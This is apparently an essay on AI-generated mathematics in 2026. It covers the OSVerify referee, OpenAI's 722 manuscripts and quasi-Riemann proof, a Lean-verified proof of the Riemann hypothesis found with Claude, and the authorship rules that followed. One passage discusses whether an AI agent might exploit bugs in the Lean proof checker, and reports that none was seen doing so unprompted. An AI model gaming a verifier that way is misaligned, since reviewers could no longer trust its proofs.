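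The best-known test of OSVerify on a human-led paper concerns elliptic curves, which are defined by certain cubic equations. Every elliptic curve over the rational numbers has a map from a modular curve, a space from a different part of number theory. The two curves each give a natural way to measure along the elliptic curve, and the Manin constant *c* is the ratio between these measurements. Yuri Manin conjectured in 1971 that *c* is always 1 or −1 for the best choice of curve and map. *On The Manin Constant* (Chi, Liu and Nie, 2026) proves this with AI assistance. It shows that *c* must divide 2, then rules out 2 with a separate argument.

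OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error in an early draft that human readers and twelve rounds of AI review had missed, even though those rounds used newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The error affected three places in the paper, and OSVerify proposed repairs. This suggests that how an AI referee is organised can matter more than how strong its model is.

In another case, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof that two important bases in representation theory coincide. Codex reviewed the proof, but OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof and it passed three more AI reviews, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated it.

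These cases show that a general-purpose model's approval is weak evidence that a proof is correct, even if the model approves the proof many times. They are less informative about how OSVerify performs in general, because Liu helped build OSVerify and co-wrote the Manin paper, and people tend to publicise a tool's successes. A fair comparison would also count the false alarms on each side, since a tool that raises hundreds of objections will find some real errors even if most of its objections are wrong.

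### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

Human experts gave far more attention to one result in the release, a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, than to the others. *The Waring-Goldbach problem in short intervals under the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) defines this hypothesis as the claim that, for some fixed number θ below 1, no zero of the zeta function has a real part above θ. The full Riemann hypothesis goes further and puts every nontrivial zero on the critical line. OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis with θ = 7/8. *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) gives the full statement of the result, which also covers all Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ….

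The zeta function's zeros are symmetric about the critical line, so they all have real parts between 1/8 and 7/8. OpenAI's theorem restricts the location of every zero but does not show that any lie on the line. Claude's August theorem showed that most of them do, without restricting where the others can be.

Apart from minor factors, the standard estimate of the number of primes up to *x* is off by at most *x*<sup>θ</sup>. If *x* is 10<sup>80</sup>, there are about 5 × 10<sup>77</sup> primes, and the bound on the error is 10<sup>70</sup> with θ = 7/8 and 10<sup>40</sup> under the full Riemann hypothesis. Before October, mathematicians could not prove a bound of this form for any θ below 1.

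One standard way to exclude zeros is to show that a long sum mostly cancels. Let μ(*n*) be 0 if a square larger than 1 divides *n*, and otherwise 1 or −1 depending on whether *n* has an even or odd number of prime factors. Then

1/ζ(*s*) = μ(1)/1<sup>*s*</sup> + μ(2)/2<sup>*s*</sup> + μ(3)/3<sup>*s*</sup> + …

wherever the series converges. At a zero of ζ, the left side would be infinite. If the sum of μ(*n*) up to *X* is never larger than about *X*<sup>θ</sup>, the series converges whenever the real part of *s* is above θ, so there can be no zeros there. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ[i]* (2026), a variant from November, ends with a step of this kind for a more complicated sum, which it bounds by about *X*<sup>599/600</sup>. Its author supplied the idea, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first proof and the author improved it, so it probably belongs in class C.

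Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University and Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech were among the number theorists who worked through OpenAI's proof, which relies partly on techniques the two had pioneered. Dunn told Quanta Magazine that the proof was "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", though mathematicians had long expected one to need new concepts. Radziwiłł called the implications "staggering", because most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker version. Many applications only need the error to be smaller than *x* by a factor of some fixed power of *x*, which any θ below 1 provides.

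Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who had proved the theorem would get "an instant Fields Medal", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). That puts the theorem at level 3 or above on Feng and colleagues' scale.

Other researchers began to extend the result within days. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026), dated 12 October, enlarges the zero-free region and has its own Lean proofs. On the same day, Thorner (2026), in *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions*, extended the idea to every number field, but with a much narrower zero-free region, where the real part is above 1 − 1/6000. A system called AxiomProver generated that proof and verified it in Lean. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) appeared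 by mid-October. *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) cites at least five such works from that month.

Mathematicians digested the theorem quickly for reasons that don't apply to most of the 722 manuscripts. The problem was famous enough for leading experts to drop other work, and they already knew the methods. The manuscript was also one of the few that a person had edited. In November a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis superseded the theorem, but mathematicians had already learned that known tools could prove much more than they had thought.

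### Who pays for the checking

OpenAI says early release benefits mathematics because the results can enable further progress, and that it needs to test its internal models on such problems to develop better tools for scientists. 金融界's report on the withdrawals quoted a spokesperson who described correction as an iterative process, as with any research manuscript. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis supports the case for early release. If OpenAI had waited until every manuscript was polished, other researchers would have started their extensions later, and some might have spent months on problems that the model had already solved.

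The Association for Human Mathematics, a group that campaigns to protect mathematics from AI, responded that mathematicians had not asked for this work. It called the publication of more than 700 files at once a display of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao reposted the statement. The mathematician Henry Cohn had argued more narrowly in September that producing AI-generated solutions without verifying them can irresponsibly shift a lot of work onto other researchers, an objection Nie and colleagues cite.

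Cohn's objection is hard to answer because generating a proof now takes much less work than refereeing it. First Proof's second round needed thirty specialists to grade 39 solutions. At that ratio, 722 manuscripts would need more than 550 specialists, and many of the manuscripts are harder to read than those solutions. A human author who submits a careless paper takes up a few referees' time and risks their own reputation, whereas a company can publish hundreds of papers at once with no named author accountable for any of them.

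OpenAI could have done more of this work itself. Liu estimates that an OSVerify review uses less than a tenth of a weekly ChatGPT Pro quota, so reviewing all 722 manuscripts would have taken at most about 72 weekly quotas, or less than $4,000 at $200 a month. People would still have had to assess the objections, but OpenAI could at least have asked its model to respond to them before publication. The company also formalized some of the results, and mathematicians can use those with much less reading.

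*Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) builds on the Lean proof of another manuscript in the release, deliberately avoids relying on that manuscript's text, and checks the combined proof with the independent checker nanoda. A more cautious paper lowers the upper bound on the de Bruijn–Newman constant from 0.2 to 0.13963. The constant is zero exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. The paper's theorem explicitly assumes the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, because its author had examined neither OpenAI's proof of that hypothesis nor the formalization.

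Even if everything were formalized as quickly as possible, someone would still have to check the definitions, and problems in hasty ones can affect all the later work that builds on them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome a large, coordinated effort but warn that a poorly done one would probably "do lasting damage".

OpenAI has promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on major results produced by AI. This would help experts understand theorems like the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which they were already eager to study. It would help less with the hundreds of minor manuscripts, where a single specialist may have to spend a week checking whether a lemma is true.

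## The Riemann hypothesis: a machine-checked proof that nobody has read in full

On 20 November 2026, about six weeks after OpenAI's bulk release, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He released about 17 million lines of Lean and what *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes as a four-page note, but no paper. Within a day the Lean community had confirmed that the proof is correct. Nobody has read all of it, and number theorists are still trying to extract its ideas.

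### What the hypothesis says about primes

The Riemann hypothesis limits how irregularly the primes can be spread among the whole numbers. There are 78,498 primes below one million. A standard estimate, the logarithmic integral, gives 78,628, which is 130 too many. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected such errors with the zeros of the zeta function, which is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + …

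when the real part of *s* is above 1, and which has a natural extension to every other complex number except 1. Each zero adds a wave to the error, and the wave's height grows roughly like *x*<sup>σ</sup>, where σ is the zero's real part. The hypothesis is that σ = 1/2 for every zero except the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Lowell Schoenfeld proved in 1976 that, if this is true, the error is below √*x* log *x* / 8π for every *x* from 2,657 upwards. At one million the limit is about 550.

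In August Claude had shown that more than two thirds of the zeros lie on this line, and in October OpenAI had proved a quasi-Riemann hypothesis, showing that all of them lie within 3/8 of it. After the October result, Terence Tao predicted that a team of humans and AI might prove the full hypothesis by 2050, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). Alpöge's proof also covers the generalized hypothesis, which is the same claim for all Dirichlet L-functions.

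### Where Claude took over

Alpöge had wanted to try to prove the hypothesis since he was a student and had learned number theory with that in mind. By his account, he supplied the starting point and the direction, and Claude supplied most of the technical mathematics near the end.

The proof derives from Sergei Stepanov's method for a simpler version of the hypothesis, about equations in finite number systems. To show that such an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a nonzero polynomial that vanishes to order *m* at every solution, meaning that its first *m* − 1 derivatives vanish there too. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* roots when each is counted as often as it repeats. If there are *N* solutions, *mN* is at most *D*, so *N* is at most *D*/*m*, and a large *m* gives a strong bound. The method is hard to extend to the ordinary primes because repeated roots depend on derivatives,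 and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a toy problem, one of them new, and he steered the work towards a similar situation for the primes. There, a substitute for repeated roots came from theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries. Once he and Claude had the equivalent of a double root, Alpöge was confident that more lifts would finish the proof. But he knew little about the larger symmetry groups that these lifts required, and Claude did most of the work from then on. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". For a sum over primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts, or a thousand lifts for a sum up to one million.

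This probably makes the proof class C on Feng and colleagues' scale, because the approach and the technical argument were both essential. The evidence is Alpöge's recollection and a timeline that Claude compiled for him, which starts on 6 October. He warns that his descriptions of the parts Claude understood better are paraphrases of an AI summary and may make no sense. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Quanta Magazine contrasted Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

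Alpöge announced the result under his own name, "working with Claude". The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether such a proof qualifies for its $1 million prize (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

### Four checks in a day

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any proof in Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities dated 21 November, answers them in turn.

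| Question | How people checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's definition | It matches |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people built it independently | No errors, and everyone got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two tools compared its theorem with a separate file that imports only Mathlib | Exact match |
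| Is the proof valid? | Several proof checkers went through the exported proof | All accepted it |

The first check was unusually easy. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit this proof. Mathlib defines the hypothesis as the claim that if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, and *s* is not 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the first exception covers exactly −2, −4, −6 and so on. The second exception is there because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives the zeta function an artificial value at 1, where it is really infinite.

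Other theorems are much harder to state. In November the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the building blocks of all finite groups. According to Xena, about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what the theorem means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT logged the other checks as they finished. All 175,187 files compiled, and the five main theorems, which include the generalized hypothesis, depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also confirms that the Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. This matters because someone who altered Mathlib's definition of the zeta function could prove a different theorem under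 the same name.

The exported proof is a 62-gigabyte file of elementary steps, with no code that could interfere with the programs reading it. The program nanoda checked it in 28 minutes on a large machine.

Agreement between checkers is reassuring only if they don't share weaknesses. After Ramana Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture fooled both nanoda and Lean's kernel, Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (July 2026) questioned the value of independent checkers. Its author knew of no case in which one had caught a false proof that the main kernel had accepted.

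By November Lean had a better safeguard, a checker called con-leche that comes with a proof of its correctness. Everything it accepts has a model in ordinary set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory is inconsistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Claude wrote con-leche and the proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still introduce errors, so Breitner used AI to translate it into another programming language, Rust, and proved that this version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The same compiler bug is very unlikely to affect both versions.

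The copies of con-leche and con-ron supplied with Lean could not check Alpöge's proof at first, because it uses a kind of definition that they did not support. Updated versions accepted it. Claude helped write both the proof and two of the programs that checked it, but nanoda and Lean's own kernel do not depend on con-leche. A deliberate trick also seems unlikely. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

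### What the checks leave unexamined

The checks compare only the main theorems with ordinary mathematics. Those theorems use Mathlib's definitions, so a strange definition in the middle of the 17 million lines cannot make the final result false. It could still mislead a mathematician who reuses an intermediate lemma. Bastounis and colleagues could look for mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof by comparing the Lean code with the English manuscript, but Alpöge's proof had no English version.

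Specialists also have to work out which ideas are new, since Lean does not record where a step came from. The main complaint about the proof now is that it passes every test but nobody can explain why it works.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Claude had already produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was comparable in size. The theorem states that *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993 and repaired a gap in it with Richard Taylor. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that an internal Anthropic model began to formalize the theorem on 7 August 2026 and took about eleven days. Apart from setting the goal, people wrote no mathematics for the run, although Claude could follow published work.

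The proof has more than 13.4 million lines and takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. It follows a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument, but covers only prime exponents of at least 17. For the smaller odd primes, Anthropic could rely on an earlier formalization by four mathematicians, which covers the "regular" primes. These include every odd prime below 37. The odd primes and *n* = 4, which Fermat proved himself, are enough because every exponent above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime.

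Buzzard has a five-year, £1 million grant to formalize a more modern proof of the same theorem. He ran Comparator on Anthropic's code and confirmed that it was correct. In Xena's *FLT* (2026) he writes that mathematically the work "tells us essentially nothing", because he was already 99.9% sure of the theorem and the code follows the early literature. He considered the work important because it showed that AI could formalize thousands of pages of difficult mathematics in under two weeks. He will continue his own project, partly because he promised a document that helps people explore the modern proof, and he doubted that Anthropic would write one.

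The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis came before any readable proof, and it was the only one that anyone could examine. Fermat's theorem had a readable proof three decades before it had a formal one. The Fermat run made it believable that a formal proof could come first, because it showed that Claude could formalize deep number theory on such a scale.

### From 250,000 pages to a readable argument

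Alpöge tried to produce an English version. The generated text passed 250,000 pages, and he decided not to publish what he called a "travesty of 'slop'". He looked at Theorem 1 and found that it began with an explanation that a number different from 1/2 must be either larger or smaller than 1/2.

Some of the length comes from the mathematics the proof needs. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist, told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. An ordinary paper would cite those results, but a Lean proof has to include any that Mathlib lacks. Much of the rest was avoidable. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. The readable edition has about 300,000 lines, and the compact edition has about 76,000, less than half a percent of the original. *Alpöge/Claude proof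 of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the compact edition passed Comparator and six kernels.

One part of the strategy is easy to follow. According to the timeline, by 20 October Alpöge and Claude had settled on a sum over the powers of primes. Let Λ(*n*) be log *p* if *n* is a power of a prime *p*, and 0 otherwise, and let

*E*(*X*) = Σ<sub>*n* ≤ *X*</sub> Λ(*n*)(*X*/*n* − 1) − *X* log *X* + (1 + γ)*X*,

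where γ is about 0.577. The last two terms remove the sum's expected size. By a classical formula, what remains is a bounded amount plus

Σ<sub>ρ</sub> *X*<sup>ρ</sup> / (ρ(1 − ρ)),

with one term for each nontrivial zero ρ. A zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave whose height grows like *X*<sup>0.6</sup>. An old theorem of Edmund Landau implies that the other waves could not keep cancelling its upward swings. So if *E*(*X*) never rises above a constant times √*X*, no zero has a real part above 1/2. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so none can have a smaller real part either.

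The hard part is proving an upper bound of this kind. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written a 265-page guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini. Its main inequality is also an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from that inequality and two further estimates. It proves the two estimates from published theorems, but only reduces the main inequality to thirteen other statements. It does not fully prove any of these, and it relies on the Lean code for some of what it needs.

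Buzzard's remark that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", which McBurnett quotes, is therefore about a missing explanation rather than doubt about the theorem. Mathematicians know why a strong enough bound on the primes would force the zeros onto the line, but they could not yet point to the few ideas that make such a bound hold. With the Jacobian counterexample, by contrast, Tao could within two days trace the collision of three points to the three factors of a cubic.

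Other people are working on the same problem. McBurnett lists Rubinstein's 45-page outline of the shortened proof, Jimmie Adriazola's 73-page account, which states which steps are taken on trust, and Bartosz Naskręcki's interactive map with links to the Lean code. Torres reports that Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. Alpöge thinks the argument will become much simpler, perhaps very soon, and Sernau's version appeared within a week.

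### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

Some critics deny that this is a proof in the full sense. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand. They give two reasons. First, readers of a proof should not have to take anyone's word for it, because in principle they can follow each step themselves. Second, finding a proof has usually required understanding the ideas that make the theorem true, and other mathematicians then use those ideas to develop the subject.

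The first reason is weaker than it looks. Anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can download the exported proof and check it without taking Alpöge's or Anthropic's word for the result. They do have to trust the software, but mathematicians already trust one another's long proofs in fields outside their own, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills well over 10,000 journal pages, and most people who use it have read very few of them.

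A readable proof can also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. It was easier to understand than the machine-checked proof. But according to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents formalized the draft and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself, so the draft does not prove it.

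A more direct reply to De Toffoli and Duede is that the hypothesis is now known to be true and people can use it. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) points out that mathematicians have proved hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of them now hold without the "if". One is Schoenfeld's bound on the error in a standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number. Gary Miller also proposed a test for primality in 1976 whose answers were certain only if the generalized hypothesis was true. A later version tries at most 2(log *n*)² values to decide whether *n* is prime, or about 106,000 for a 100-digit number. People can now rely on that test without understanding the proof.

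This reply refutes the claim that the triumph is empty, but it does not answer the second reason. Most number theorists already believed the hypothesis and had worked out its consequences, and since 2002 computer scientists have had a fast primality test that does not depend on it. Mathematicians hoped a proof would give them a method for other problems. The method does seem reusable, since Axiom extended it to further families of number fields within ten days, although that result still assumes three published theorems. But the extension shows that a company with powerful models can adapt the argument, not that people have learned from it. De Toffoli and Duede are right that this kind of understanding is missing. Still, it would be clearer to say that the theorem has a proof and needs an explanation than to reserve the word "proof" for arguments that also explain.

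### The right proof after the first proof

Before Alpöge's proof existed, Tao had already argued for putting more effort into explanations. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, his public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians that summer, he predicted that proofs would go from scarce to abundant. Journals and prizes developed when proofs were scarce, so they mainly reward whoever proves a result first. Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for digestion, which for him includes exposition, refereeing and publication. He calls the last stage canonicalization, when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". McBurnett quotes him as calling this "the most valuable part of the entire process".

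The Riemann case supports Tao's account of the incentives. Alpöge admits that he presented the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, because he felt he could not bear to wait. He intends to understand it, speak about it and write it up properly. Under the present system he already has credit for the theorem, while Rubinstein and Adriazola are doing work that traditionally earns much less credit.

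Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT go further than Tao. In an essay that McBurnett summarises, they expect the custom of treating theorems as their discoverers' property to disappear. They compare proofs to gold in a city where visitors have learned to make it, so that gold becomes plentiful and no longer works as money. Etingof discloses that he has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July and says he held these views before then.

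One difficulty with this proposal is that AI can also do some of the digestion. Rubinstein directed three models to write his guide, and Claude helped to shorten the proof. If models become good at explaining proofs, a clear exposition will be no better evidence of a person's understanding than a new theorem. For now, Tao considers AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed", because models dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the interesting ones. The opening of Alpöge's 250,000 pages is an example of this.

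People still want to hear the proof explained by someone who can answer questions. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

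## Rules for authorship, disclosure, publication and hiring

Mathematical publishing relies on authors who understand their papers, have checked them and can answer questions about them. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts have no such author, and Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis before he had mastered all of it. In 2026 mathematicians began writing rules for cases like these. They can't enforce most of these rules on a company, but conferences and universities can enforce their own on people who need publications and jobs.

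### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025 about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists met at the Lorentz Center in Leiden. Sixteen people then spent eight months drafting the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) and published it on 2 June. Jim Portegies, who convened the group, told Scientific American that commercial interest leads companies to keep their methods private. For example, Google DeepMind took more than a year to publish the methods behind AlphaProof's 2024 olympiad results.

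The working group describes five threats:

- Models produce plausible but wrong arguments faster than referees can check them, and a formal proof can mistranslate the theorem it is supposed to establish.
- Models reproduce ideas without citing the people who had them.
- Universities and funders may start to reward the use of AI for its own sake, which would disadvantage people who lack access to it or refuse to use it.
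- Companies announce results in press releases, often without a paper that experts can evaluate.
- Researchers may choose questions because AI can answer them, not because the questions matter.

Eleven of the 23 recommendations are for individual mathematicians, who should include a section called "Tool and computational resource disclosure" in each paper. The human authors alone are responsible for the correctness of the arguments and the completeness of the citations. Because models are bad at crediting sources, authors should search for earlier work and say in the paper which ideas they could not attribute satisfactorily. Referees who use AI should disclose it too.

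The working group addresses eight recommendations to mathematical organisations and non-profit funders. It wants them to lead in writing journal policies, which might require a human description of the central arguments or, where appropriate, a formal proof. It also wants them to insist on peer-reviewed publication, and on consent before anyone trains a model on an author's work. In its last four recommendations, the group calls on policymakers to regulate the AI industry and pay for public computing.

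The Declaration has no numbered recommendations for companies, because mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions. The working group asks only that collaborations with industry meet the standards it sets for everyone else, and that employees remain free to criticise their employers. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the Declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

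The Declaration's hardest provision to apply is that credit and responsibility belong to humans and "should not be given to automated systems". Crediting a person would be misleading when a model has found the whole argument, which is why OpenAI's attribution policy forbids claims of human authorship in such cases, but a person still needs to take responsibility. Claude's paper on the zeros of the zeta function separates the two by listing Claude as the author and naming two people who answer for its communication. This breaks the Declaration's rule on credit but partly satisfies its rule on responsibility.

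### Nine advisers and OpenAI

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, a group of Fields medallists published a statement about a "severe misalignment" between AI companies and mathematicians. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) reports that about 8,000 people had endorsed it by late September. OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians decided, with OpenAI's agreement, to set up an independent group instead.

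The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the advisory group AGMAI. AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* lists the members as François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. They advise any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics, but have no power over the company's decisions. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, adds that the members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits their public statements, apart from obvious confidentiality requirements.

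On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, and that it wanted advice on how to release the results. This was the urgent first task of the advisory group (AGMAI), which asked mathematicians for their views and received over 600 replies. It published its recommendations eight days later.

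AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that nobody else can use. The group wrote its other recommendations assuming that companies will continue anyway. A mathematician who fully understands a result should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. If nobody understands it yet, the company has further duties. The table compares the main ones with what OpenAI announced when it released its 722 manuscripts on 6 October.

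| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | OpenAI used an internal model and called further tests of this kind important |
| Publish the prompts | The announcement does not mention any |
| Summarise the model's reasoning for each result | Ten summaries, for 372 families of results |
| Give the time and estimated cost for each result | Estimates of computing, with an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
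| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the company chose the problems | Statistics on the number of problems attempted, about 4,000 |
| Search the literature and cite related ideas | A promise of better citations in future releases |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository, while it explores alternatives |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Lean versions of many proofs, with more to follow |
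| Pay for work on human understanding, with independent institutions distributing the money | A promise to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI's most useful concession was disclosing the number of attempts, which it had not done for its ten results in August. But it didn't release the prompts, so outsiders can't check what people told the model. The missing literature search is harder to excuse, because OpenAI could have had a model do much of it before publication.

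The Association for Human Mathematics objected that OpenAI was using the advisers to gain legitimacy while ignoring their main request. Its statement (AHM, 2026) calls this "total disregard for the norms of scientific research". "Total" is too strong, since OpenAI followed several of the recommendations at least in part. But the association is right about the main request. AGMAI, quoted by Constantin, made that request because of the risk of "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". More disclosure would not remove that risk, because a mathematician who knows the prompt still can't run the model.

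When OpenAI released the exponential time refutation, it also let its outside "shepherds" advise on how to publish the results. This gave mathematicians more influence over the release, although OpenAI still decided which experts to approach. AGMAI wants the community, not companies, to lead the work of understanding.

### What preprint sites and journals require

Most mathematicians post their papers on arXiv before publication. In January 2023 arXiv announced that authors should report significant use of text-generating AI, that each author is responsible for the whole paper however its contents were generated, and that a program cannot be an author. Springer Nature, which publishes the leading journal *Inventiones Mathematicae*, adopted similar rules that year. It does not accept language models as authors and asks authors to document their use in the paper, except for AI-assisted copy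 editing. The American Mathematical Society, the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics and the International Mathematical Union's publishing committee have also issued material on AI. The Leiden working group describes this material as complementary to its own.

The 2023 rules are consistent on authorship, but they let authors decide how much detail to give about their use of AI. A sentence such as "we used ChatGPT" could satisfy them whether the model corrected the grammar or found the proof. They also don't require authors to report the number of failed attempts. AGMAI's list is much more specific, but it is for companies, and a mathematician who runs the same model independently has no equivalent list.

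Hexagon, the preprint site where Anthropic posted its 3-SAT algorithm, is more open than arXiv. Its labels for AI-written text and human understanding let an author admit that people understand only "some parts" of a proof. An author could hardly admit this on arXiv, which requires authors to take responsibility for every line. The label warns readers that they may be the first people to try reading the proof, though it doesn't make the proof any easier to read.

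Disclosure also lets researchers study how mathematicians use AI. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) tracks substantive AI use in recent arXiv papers and finds rapid growth. It counts only disclosed use, so its figures are a minimum. Some of the growth could also come from authors becoming more willing to disclose their use of AI.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao warns of the Declaration's disclosure rule that the outcome to avoid "at all costs" is authors hiding their use of AI for fear of criticism. A disclosure rule therefore works only if authors are not penalized for following it.

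### A conference limits submissions

Theoretical computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, which have fixed deadlines and a limited supply of referees. STOC is one of the most important. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee argues that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. It therefore adopted experimental rules for the 2027 edition:

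- An author may submit at most five papers.
- Submissions are public and carry the authors' names.
- Each submission needs a video in which an author explains the work.
- Authors and referees may both use AI.

In November the public list showed 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as either of the two previous editions received. The cap evidently did not keep the total down, though nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. The cap limits how many papers each person can submit, but a thousand people could still submit two each.

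Publishing submitters' names, even when the committee rejects their work, may discourage careless submissions. The video tests whether at least one author can explain the argument, which a written paper no longer shows. The test is weak, because an author can rehearse a script that a model wrote, and nobody can ask questions during a recording.

Universities face a similar problem when they hire. A long list of papers used to be decent evidence of years of work, but a candidate with a good model can now produce such a list in months. A group of theory faculty has urged hiring committees to consider at most three works that a candidate produced from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. Lance Fortnow discusses the proposal in *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026). The limit removes most of the reward for producing papers in bulk.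 But someone who finished a doctorate in 2025 can still present all their earlier papers, while a student who started after the cut-off can present only three. The interview therefore matters more for younger candidates.

### A survey of early-career mathematicians

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked graduate students and postdocs what they thought of these changes. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* reports 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85% of the respondents were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. The survey was open from 17 September to 8 October, and almost everyone answered before OpenAI's bulk release on 6 October.

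One question was whether respondents had become more or less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Of the 266 who answered, 69.9% said less likely. Somebody whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% would give the same answer as somebody who had decided to quit, so the figure doesn't measure how many plan to leave. The question didn't mention AI, so worries about funding could have contributed.

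The sample may not be representative either. Brandenberger and her colleagues asked acquaintances to forward the survey to their departments, and it also spread by word of mouth and in conference group chats. Nobody knows how many people saw it but didn't respond, and those with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to respond. Brandenberger and her colleagues call it an "informal temperature check" and warn against treating it as rigorous data. Even so, 186 young mathematicians feel less likely to stay, which is serious for a small profession.

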